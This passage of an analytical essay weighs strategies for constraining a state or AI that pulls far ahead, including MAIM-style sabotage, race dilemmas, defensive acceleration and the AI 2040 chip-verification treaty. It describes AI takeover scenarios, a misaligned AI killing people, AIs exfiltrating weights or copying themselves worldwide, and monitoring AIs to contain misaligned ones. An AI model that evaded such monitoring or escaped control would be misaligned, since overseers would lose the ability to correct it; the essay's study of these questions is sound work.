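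As long as the veto works, other countries can still stop the leader, so it isn't dominant. They lose that power once the leader no longer needs the restricted chips. The hardware could therefore delay or prevent dominance, but it couldn't restrain an agent that had become dominant anyway.

### How a leading state might reassure others

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if its adversaries feared that it would use powerful AI to end their existence as independent states. They worry that a fearful adversary might start a preventive war, as in Fearon's model. They want the United States to show restraint, by which they mean deciding not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if AI would make this easy.

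Spending money to show good intentions wouldn't work, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount. It has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is dominant. A public promise is slightly better, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States once it is dominant.

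The United States could make the penalty more concrete by leaving a deposit in a country it doesn't control. Patell and Guest suggest that it could keep many of its AI chips there and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host could destroy the chips. To keep them, the United States would have to seize them while attacking the adversary, which is harder than only attacking the adversary. But a deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

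They also discuss weapons that could be used only for defence, such as a missile that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. It is much easier to build a missile that detects its location than one that determines who started a war. But such limits would have to cover most of the American arsenal, and adversaries would need to know that the United States wasn't secretly building other weapons.

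Another possibility is a switch that would automatically cut power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. An adversary might try to trigger it with false evidence. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a partly automatic penalty, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. So even an automatic penalty may need other countries to carry it out.

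Patell and Guest concede that the more ambitious measures need major technical advances and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. The measures would probably not fully reassure adversaries who were convinced both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage against them. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassuring adversaries who are unsure.

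An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty can help reassurance prevent a war. Suppose an adversary would lose 100 units if the United States destroyed it and 8 if it fought a preventive war. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being destroyed is above 8 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the adversary. The overall chance is 10 percent, so it attacks. If the United States can offer reassurance that halves the last figure, the overall chance falls to 5 percent and the adversary doesn't attack. But if the adversary is certain that the United States will gain the advantage, the same reassurance only reduces the chance from 40 to 20 percent, and it still attacks.

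Preventing that war would be valuable, but it wouldn't protect the adversary from the United States later. If the reassurance proved false, the adversary would have given up its last chance to stop the United States.

### Getting round a lock

These bindings work in different ways, and most of them would eventually stop working.

| Binding | How it works | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A parliament that can remove the ruler or withhold taxes | By force or by withholding money | Until the ruler can resist removal and has other income |
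| Several key holders inside the project | By force within the agent | Until one can overrule or replace the others |
| A state's AIs that refuse certain orders | By delaying the state | Until it can retrain or replace them |
| A dominant AI's own refusal to harm people | By the agent's motives | As long as it and its successors keep those motives |
| Chips that need several countries' approval | By force, then by delay | Until the leader has enough other chips |
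| A deposit held abroad | By a penalty | Until the leader can recover it or no longer needs it |

A lock holds only if the dominant agent can't replace, copy or seize what the lock controls. Restricted chips don't constrain an agent that can make its own. Restrictions on a model fail if somebody can copy its weights onto ordinary chips, and a deposit abroad fails if the agent can take it back before the host destroys it. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something that AI couldn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The dominant agent couldn't replace these, but it could try to seize them, and they might not matter to an AI.

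## Do strategies that rely on rivals still work when the leader pulls away?

If a dominant agent can replace or seize whatever constrains it, other powers have to act while they can still affect it. They might sabotage its AI, threaten war, obtain similar AIs, or build defences it can't break. Each strategy can work when the leader is somewhat ahead, but they differ greatly in how large that lead can be.

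### Sabotaging the leader's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should try.

The rivals start with espionage, to find out how advanced the project is. They can then sabotage it covertly, for example by blackmailing an employee into corrupting the training data. If that fails, they can openly use cyberattacks to shut down the data centres' cooling or power, and then bomb the data centres. As a last resort, they can threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating one step at a time gives the leader several chances to back down.

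States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But neither Iran nor Nazi Germany could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China both could.

A rival country that is years behind in AI could still hit a data centre with a missile, but it has to act in time. Suppose automated AI research would take nine months to produce an AI that could protect its own data centres. If rivals need three months to notice the research, two to agree on a response and one to carry it out, they have three months to spare. If the research takes only five months, they are a month too late.

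Rivals might not notice that the leader is pulling away. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear attack is easy to see coming, while a state could hide an AI project or spread it over many sites. Even a rival that could see the buildings might misjudge what the AI inside them can do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, adds that the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues is partly circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

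Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a frontier project needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have lax security. This is a good answer for today's projects, but a weaker one for a future project that has few human staff to recruit as spies and uses AIs to guard its computers.

Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of a huge number of AIs designing the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a rival could act, and that AI's contribution to research will probably grow smoothly. If AIs did 50 percent of a laboratory's research one year and 95 percent two years later, there might be no obvious moment to attack. MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at the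 production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. These are easier to monitor, but such a limit would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be enough time, because most projections put the step from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a national blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, and the United States could still retaliate afterwards. If a rival recognises too late that a leader has gone too far, it may no longer be able to respond.

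Another objection is that sabotage might delay a project without stopping it. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about AI, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but both projects continued. If sabotage cut a project's speed by two-thirds, nine months of work would take 27. Rivals could use that time to catch up or negotiate. But if each side slowed the other equally, the leader would still finish first.

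Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues question whether the threat would deter anyone. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Rehman's group argues that a state might as well pursue its AI project, because it loses the project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. Its rivals could then consider "sober next steps". This answers the objection only if those steps are worse for the state than losing the project, so the deterrent is ultimately the threat of a wider war.

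Both sides can make that threat. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence carries such dangers, and that agreed steps and better communication would reduce them. They are probably right that a planned response is safer than an improvised one, but this doesn't show that a government would carry out the plan.

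A government would also have to believe that superintelligence threatened its survival. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. A government that agreed with her would be unlikely to risk a war over a data centre.

MAIM could at best be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can verify that others are complying with limits on AI. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, so that rivals could threaten only missile strikes, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". If the leader could also intercept the missiles, or its AI had copied itself to computers worldwide, the rivals would have no threat left.

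### Why a race could endanger the winner

People who want the United States to build superintelligence before China does assume that the first country to have it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that, on these assumptions, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. China might expect to keep such a war limited, whereas an American victory in the race could be permanent.

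Secrecy wouldn't solve this problem. If Chinese spies could steal the project's research, China could keep up. If they couldn't, China might attack instead. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States has no need to race against it.
- The United States hides how far it has got, which is hard because a large project uses so much electricity and so many chips.
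- China expects to have a good chance of winning, in which case the race is too close for either side to slow down for safety.

They leave out a fourth possibility, that China understands the danger but still decides not to attack a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons why it might not attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, be unable to destroy the whole programme, or find it hard to justify a war over research that looks harmless. But the paper notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. According to the paper, an attack would be more likely if a rival's AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

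War games provide a little evidence. In one that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, while in MIRI's exercises the players often limited themselves to covert sabotage. Players don't suffer the consequences of a nuclear war, so neither finding is good evidence of what a government would do.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of an AI able to defeat the world's armies, or be taken over by the few people who commanded that AI. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly to get far ahead of all its rivals, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. If a country had a 70 percent chance of avoiding each of these three dangers, it would have only a 34 percent chance of avoiding them all.

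Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing only if the other is racing too. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is the better choice when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means p must be above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. Even a fairly suspicious government should hold back.

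This conclusion depends on how little a state would gain by racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 50 percent. If it got more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that trusts its engineers to control superintelligence, and trusts itself to rule the world with it, might well see the race that way.

Even a government that takes the danger seriously might race if it doubts its rival's restraint. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers losing control and being at China's mercy equally bad, so it races. If reliable inspections lowered the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the United States would do better to hold back.

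The United States and China may not be racing for superintelligence yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* notes that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public, and that neither country has the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. The American government has even let Nvidia sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China. The paper warns that American talk of a race could start one.

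The fear of war can restrain a leader only while its rivals could still do it serious damage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* also recommends sharing research on AI safety, which might continue to help after rivals lose the ability to fight. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, just as neither superpower wanted an unauthorised nuclear launch. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent one. A method for aligning AI would still work for a leader without rivals, although it might only make the AI obey that leader.

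### Giving more people powerful AI

Others could try to keep up with the leader instead of holding it back. One way is to publish the weights of powerful models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it away from them or switch it off.

But open weights keep people close to the frontier only if somebody keeps publishing models near it. The best open models already trail the best closed ones by some months, and that gap could grow quickly if a leader used an unpublished model to automate its research. Even with identical models, a company that can run a million copies has a thousand times as many AI workers as a university that can run a thousand.

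Duettmann, who co-wrote *Gaming the Future*, thinks a world with several AI powers may well be safer than one with a single central project. She argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of centralisation, but doesn't claim to have shown that several powers would be safer. She would like personal AIs to find and negotiate agreements among large numbers of people, who could then solve shared problems without a central authority. She also favours specialised AIs that help scientists in one field, because they would be less likely than a general agent to take over.

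Several evenly matched AIs could also give people influence that they would not have over a single one. If two rival AIs had strengths of 100 and 97, people with a strength of 5 could decide which one won. If the strengths were 100 and 50, people's choice of side would hardly affect the outcome.

The main objection to spreading capability is misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that widely available AI could give terrorists expert help with cyberattacks and pathogens. If ten million people could use a model that could design a dangerous virus, and one in a million wanted to design one, ten people would have that help. Safeguards in an open model offer little protection, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

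This is a strong argument against publishing a model that can provide such help. A company could instead sell access through its own servers and block dangerous requests, but the same control would let it cut off any customer, so everyone else would depend on the company.

Competition among laboratories avoids some of this problem, because customers can switch suppliers without anyone publishing the weights. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 paper by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, compares this arrangement with merging the laboratories into a single project. A single project might be easier to protect from spies, since it would have fewer sites and more government help, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure whether a merger would improve security, and they opposed one mainly because it would concentrate power. With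 several projects, none can easily keep the best AI to itself or charge whatever it likes.

A merger could also create the gap it was supposed to manage. In May 2025 the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China. If five American companies divided the American share equally, each would have about as much as all of China, while a project combining all five would have about five times as much as China.

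Hadshar and Davidson preferred to make AI development safer, whether in one project or several, rather than campaign for a merger. Having several laboratories is a fragile protection if they are all in one country. The government could take them over in an emergency, and the first laboratory to automate its research might leave the others behind before anyone outside knew.

To prevent that, companies could narrow the gap between their internal models and the ones they release. Withholding a model for a few months gives a company a much bigger advantage when progress is fast. But delays can be useful, as when Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to fix software flaws before its general release. A company could get much of this benefit without keeping the whole advantage to itself by telling outsiders what its internal models can do and giving many independent defenders early access.

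### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would focus on those defenders. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without making it easier to attack or control them. His examples include secure software and better ventilation to stop the spread of disease. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and may have helped it keep its decentralised government.

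How large a gap such defences can tolerate depends on how much harder attack is than defence. Suppose an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to break through. If both sides' resources doubled every six months, the defender could be up to 20 months behind and still be safe, but only a little over three months behind if they doubled every month.

Buterin used a similar idea in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) to criticise *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objected that the scenario makes the leading AI enormously powerful but leaves everyone else's defences almost unchanged. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories within a few years, he argued, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect pathogens.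 People's own AIs could also warn them when another AI was manipulating them. He therefore doubted that the world's best hope was for a well-meaning project to win the race and dominate everyone else.

This is a good criticism of any scenario in which only the attacker makes progress. But it assumes that the second-strongest AI is close behind and would help. In the ending Buterin criticises, the leading American and Chinese AIs have made a deal and built a joint successor, so neither would be likely to install the filters. People would have to install most of the filters earlier, using weaker AIs they could trust, and keep control of those filters afterwards.

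Some defences could hold against an attacker of any intelligence. Duettmann's example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Each program can reach only the parts of the computer it has explicit permission to use, and seL4's developers have proved mathematically that it enforces this restriction. Drones and other vehicles protected by seL4 withstood expert hackers in a test by the American military research agency DARPA. A superintelligence can't find a flaw that a correct proof rules out, but it could exploit faults in the hardware, which the proof assumes to be reliable, or persuade somebody to hand over a password.

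Few defences come with a proof that they work, and biological ones probably never will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* says more research is needed on whether and how anyone can shift the balance towards defence.

Researchers at RAND have applied the idea of defence to relations between states. A country that expects to survive a rival's advance has less reason to attack first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests making the American AI industry more resilient, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces in the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

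Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Countries that are behind can withstand a stronger leader if they protect their power grids and hospitals, but a leader that protects its data centres becomes harder for anyone to stop.

The table compares how large a gap each strategy can tolerate.

| Strategy | Gap it tolerates | What is left if the gap is larger |
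|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Years in AI, as long as rivals can detect the project and reach its computers in time | The threat of a wider war, while rivals can still fight one |
| Preventive war | Any gap that leaves rivals able to do serious damage | Safety methods that states have already shared |
| Open weights | Some months, if other people also have enough chips | The older models people have downloaded |
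| Several laboratories | A lead too small for one to overpower the others | The safeguards inside the leading laboratory |
| Stronger defences | A leader stronger by less than the defender's advantage | Defences the leader hasn't yet found a way around |

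## Could governments agree to stop anyone from pulling far ahead?

Sabotage, deterrence and better defences matter most once somebody is ahead. Governments could instead agree to keep anyone from pulling far ahead. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Kokotajlo directs, published the most detailed plan for this, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It presents its recommendations as a story in which the world is on course for superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. American leaders make good decisions throughout, while everyone else acts as they naturally would, and China cheats if it expects to gain by it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

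The paper calls this Plan A and compares it with four alternatives. In Plan B the American government acts without China, in Plan C the leading companies take precautions largely by themselves, and in Plan D they race with few precautions. Plan S is a global shutdown of AI development.

The authors recommend Plan A but don't expect it to happen. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives their odds as 3 to 15 percent for Plan A and 25 to 50 percent for Plan D, which leaves 35 to 72 percent for everything else. Kokotajlo put Plan A at 5 to 20 percent in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox. On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, he discussed why he had already changed his estimate.

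### Counting the chips

In the story, both governments have a reason to sign a deal. The Americans worry that AI is getting out of control, but they think China would overtake them if they slowed down alone. China has similar worries and is also behind, so it would benefit from a deal that keeps the two countries level. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

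Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the steps. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario, so his summary is well informed but not independent. The two governments first take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design these chips, and only a few factories can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Both governments order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to make sure they do.

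They then look for existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide easily. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI already maps American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other local records. Sales records from Nvidia and TSMC should lead inspectors to most of the remaining chips. The paper estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of all existing chips in these ways.

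Both countries move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. The inspectors must check that the declared work is what its owner claims and that nobody is doing undeclared work. A satellite image can reveal a new building, but it can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore treats such images as one method among several. Cankaya's working draft for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes monitoring equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres without exposing the owners' secrets. Alexander thinks such technology would take one or two years to develop.

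The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that if one side breaks the deal, the other can destroy its chips. To make the chips easy to destroy, the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. When a reader objected that Mongolia's power grid is far too small, an author replied that AI will need new power stations anyway, so AI owners might as well build them in Mongolia.

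### How long would hidden chips stay harmless?

In one branch of the story, China hides chips and trains an AI in secret. The authors assume it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents for this, a measure of computing power based on one of Nvidia's chips. They expect the world to have about 200 million at the start of 2029. If China owned 15 percent of these, the share Segal gave for 2025, it would have 30 million. The missing 1.5 percent of China's chips would be 450,000, close to the authors' figure.

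The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. One reader in the online discussion found this baffling, because without the deal an open race would have reached superintelligence about a year later. An author replied that the secret project would have far less computing power. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has. If research speed depended only on computing power, the secret project would need 200 years to do one year of that research. The authors expect it to be much faster than that, partly because it could use ideas that other laboratories published.

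How long hidden chips stay harmless depends heavily on how quickly algorithms improve. By a rough calculation, a country that hides 1.5 percent of its chips would need algorithms 67 times as efficient before those chips could do what its whole stock could do when the deal began. Algorithms now become roughly three times as efficient each year, and at that rate the hidden chips would catch up in less than four years. If the deal slowed the improvement to 1.5 times a year, catching up would take a little over ten years.

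The hidden chips would also wear out. One reader suggested that most fail after about five years. If a fifth of the working chips failed each year and the project couldn't secretly replace them, only 11 percent would still work after ten years. The project would also have to stay hidden from spies for the whole decade.

*Additional research for Plan A* says that the team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very unsure, so the estimate of more than a decade is best read as the result of one set of assumptions.

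### A ceiling that rises for everyone

In the story, the governments let companies train more capable models from the early 2030s, raising the limit for both countries at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still build the models, and people all over the world can use them.

Under the proposed deal, developers have to publish their research but keep their models' weights private. Publishing gives companies less reason to spend money on better algorithms, because competitors could copy them immediately. Most progress then comes from adding chips. The proposal is designed this way because inspectors can count chips, and governments can destroy them if the deal collapses.

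In the mid-2030s both countries stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. The authors think people could control such AIs even if they were misaligned. Connections to the outside are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy its weights out of the data centre. Guards search everyone who enters or leaves. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything these AIs do and report anything suspicious to people. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the governments stop before anyone builds one. Until about 2040, a vast number of the expert-level AIs work on alignment.

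Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer:

- Agreements break down. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran little more than two years after it took effect.
- A secret project gets closer to success every year.
- Chips and algorithms may improve so much that a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, and no inspector could find every such laboratory.
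- Delay leaves people exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

### Keeping the economies level

Even if two countries had equally capable AIs, one might use them to grow faster. If the American and Chinese economies started out the same size, and the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. It would multiply by 2.5 each year while China's multiplied by 2, so the ratio between them would grow by a factor of 1.25 a year (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9). At more familiar rates, such as 5 percent against 3 percent, the American economy would be only 21 percent larger after ten years.

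The story's governments therefore also limit economic growth. They allow AI to drive rapid growth only in special zones that all sides monitor. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* lists growth permits among the plan's mechanisms. Inspectors would have to keep the growth rates very close. If two economies started at the same size and one grew 110 percent a year while the other grew 100 percent, the first would be about 1.6 times the size of the second after ten years.

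According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the world economy would roughly double every year even under these limits, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work. Everyone would receive a share of the wealth that AI produced. Most people have influence now because employers and governments need them. Plan A could therefore keep countries level with one another while most people lost that influence.

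### Giving AIs the last word

Around 2040, once the governments are convinced that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes the final say over nuclear weapons. The American president and the leader of China still decide ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. The AIs build superintelligence only after this handover, and could take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

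This removes the danger that a leader will break the deal and start a war. But if AIs could overrule every government on the use of force and acted together, they would themselves be an unrivalled agent. Plan A keeps the gap closed for about a decade and then deliberately lets it open, so people would be safe after 2040 only if alignment work had succeeded. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of a catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

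### If somebody finds a cheaper algorithm

Some readers think the plan is wrong to focus on chips, because counting them would no longer help if researchers found a way to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One reader would therefore restrict research itself. Under this proposal, only people with security clearance could learn about advances in AI, sharing those advances would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would work in each other's laboratories.

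Kokotajlo was open to stricter rules if governments were willing to impose them, but he worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that if officials from both countries learned of a very efficient method, both governments could secretly run superintelligences. The deal would then depend on each government being too frightened of AI to do so.

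The authors reply that Plan A already tries to slow research on algorithms. But the rule that companies must publish may not slow it much. A reader objected that a company could still profit from being first. Another argued on a podcast that the right to publish would attract researchers, as it once did at DeepMind. Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, found this convincing and accepted that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

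One reader doubts that governments could agree to stop anyone from pulling far ahead, and gives an invented example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a method that makes its AI slightly better. American regulators have only 200 staff, because it is hard for an agency to more than double in size each year, and they are also handling complaints about bias and about a data centre that harms fish. By the time they look into the method, several other companies have copied it, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement.

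The reader concludes that regulators could at best halve the pace of progress. In the earlier calculation, at half today's pace, hidden chips would catch up in a little under eight years, which is less time than the plan depends on. The plan's weakest point is therefore probably its control of ideas rather than chips.

The same reader would rather have governments destroy many of the chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. If the deal then collapsed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AIs again, which would give them time to negotiate a new deal. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could give its owner a large advantage in a world that had given up advanced AI. He thought the same project would matter little in Plan A, where everyone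 has powerful AI.

### Would the deal hold?

The deal doesn't say how the two governments would settle a disagreement. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning while they work. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two leaders threaten and shout at each other by telephone until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by brute force. It adds that neither country seems likely to accept a tie-breaking rule, because any rule that suited one would probably not suit the other. An author replied that the team had discussed adding more structure and would welcome a better proposal, but that even this loose arrangement would significantly improve on the present.

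This is a fair argument that Plan A would be better than a race, but a less convincing reason for a government to sign. A country that joins gives its rival the power to destroy its most valuable industry, and will want to know what would happen before anyone used that power.

Mutual destruction might also be less stable for chips than for nuclear weapons. As with MAIM, there may be no obvious moment to act. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that vulnerable data centres could tempt a rival to seize or destroy them first, or to act on a false alarm. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although their governments might refuse.

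A government might destroy the chips even if nobody had cheated. Suppose each economy produces 100 units, and 60 of the American units depend on AI chips but only 30 of the Chinese ones do. If both countries lost all their chips, the United States would produce 40 units and China 70, leaving China poorer than before but well ahead of the United States.

China may not want a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident government might not believe that this lag in AI threatened its survival. The author who replied accepted that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but added that the United States would have more reason to sign if China were catching up. Another reader argued that even if a deal would be good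 for China, it might reduce the power of the Communist Party leaders who would have to approve it.

### Could enforcement create a dominant power?

Inspectors checking what the chips are doing would have physical access to what people ask AIs and what the AIs answer. If almost all work depended on AI, governments could watch almost everything. The plan lets some data centres promise not to keep customers' questions. Worldwide, it allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents to run with a full promise, 100 million with a partial one and 100 billion with none. At those limits, only about 0.1 percent of the computing power would come with any promise of privacy.

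Replying to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one author said that Plan A would still work with much more privacy, and even without its ban on publishing the weights of more advanced models. He thought surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. A critic answered that governments able to set up Plan A could just as easily leave out the privacy, and would have every reason to.

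Alexander dismisses the objection that regulating AI chips would require a global police state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley hear of an ordinary regulation and insist that only a world dictatorship could enforce it. Alexander is probably right about counting chips, which would mostly affect a few manufacturers and the owners of large data centres. The police-state objection is much stronger when inspectors can read what millions of people ask an AI.

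The deal would also divide power unevenly. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that it wouldn't have a single global regulator, and that the United States and China could each still destroy the other's chips. Other countries would get data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but they would join as observers without a real vote and couldn't stop anything the two governments agreed on. The United States and China would together be an unrivalled coalition for as long as they cooperated.

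### Stopping altogether, or building one AI together

MIRI proposes stopping much earlier than Plan A does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries introduce controls in stages and postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, defines superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Any AI development beyond the treaty's limits would need approval from an international agency.

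This leaves a much larger margin for error than stopping at the level of the best human experts, because it doesn't rely on guards to contain very clever AIs. But people would give up many benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. A halt would also leave fewer capable AIs to help with alignment, although people would have more years to work on it themselves.

*Plan A* doubts that a halt would last. If it collapsed after 20 years, the race might resume with far better chips. To prevent this, MIRI's treaty would control the machines that make chips more strictly than the chips themselves. Article VI in *If Anyone Builds It* presumes that member states may buy AI chips, which are typically useful for only a few years. It makes no such presumption for the machines, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

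Governments could also build advanced AI together. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a joint international project that alone could legally build certain kinds of advanced AI. No country could legally pull ahead of the others, but the project would be far ahead of everyone else, so it would matter a great deal who could stop it.

One safeguard would be to divide its computers among several states. If three states each hosted a third and could switch off their own share, a state that seized the computers on its territory would have only half as much computing power as the other two combined. But the finished model might run on far fewer chips than it took to train. A state with a copy might then no longer need the others, and hardware locks could only delay this.

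### Where diplomacy stands

By early October 2026, governments had agreed to talk about advanced AI but not to limit it. Axios reported in September that after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The next exchange is due by November. The channel might help prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but it doesn't give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

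The companies have gone slightly further, at least in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. He also committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement for the companies to "self-police". On the same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A company that broke the accord would face bad publicity but no legal penalty, and it doesn't bind any company in China.

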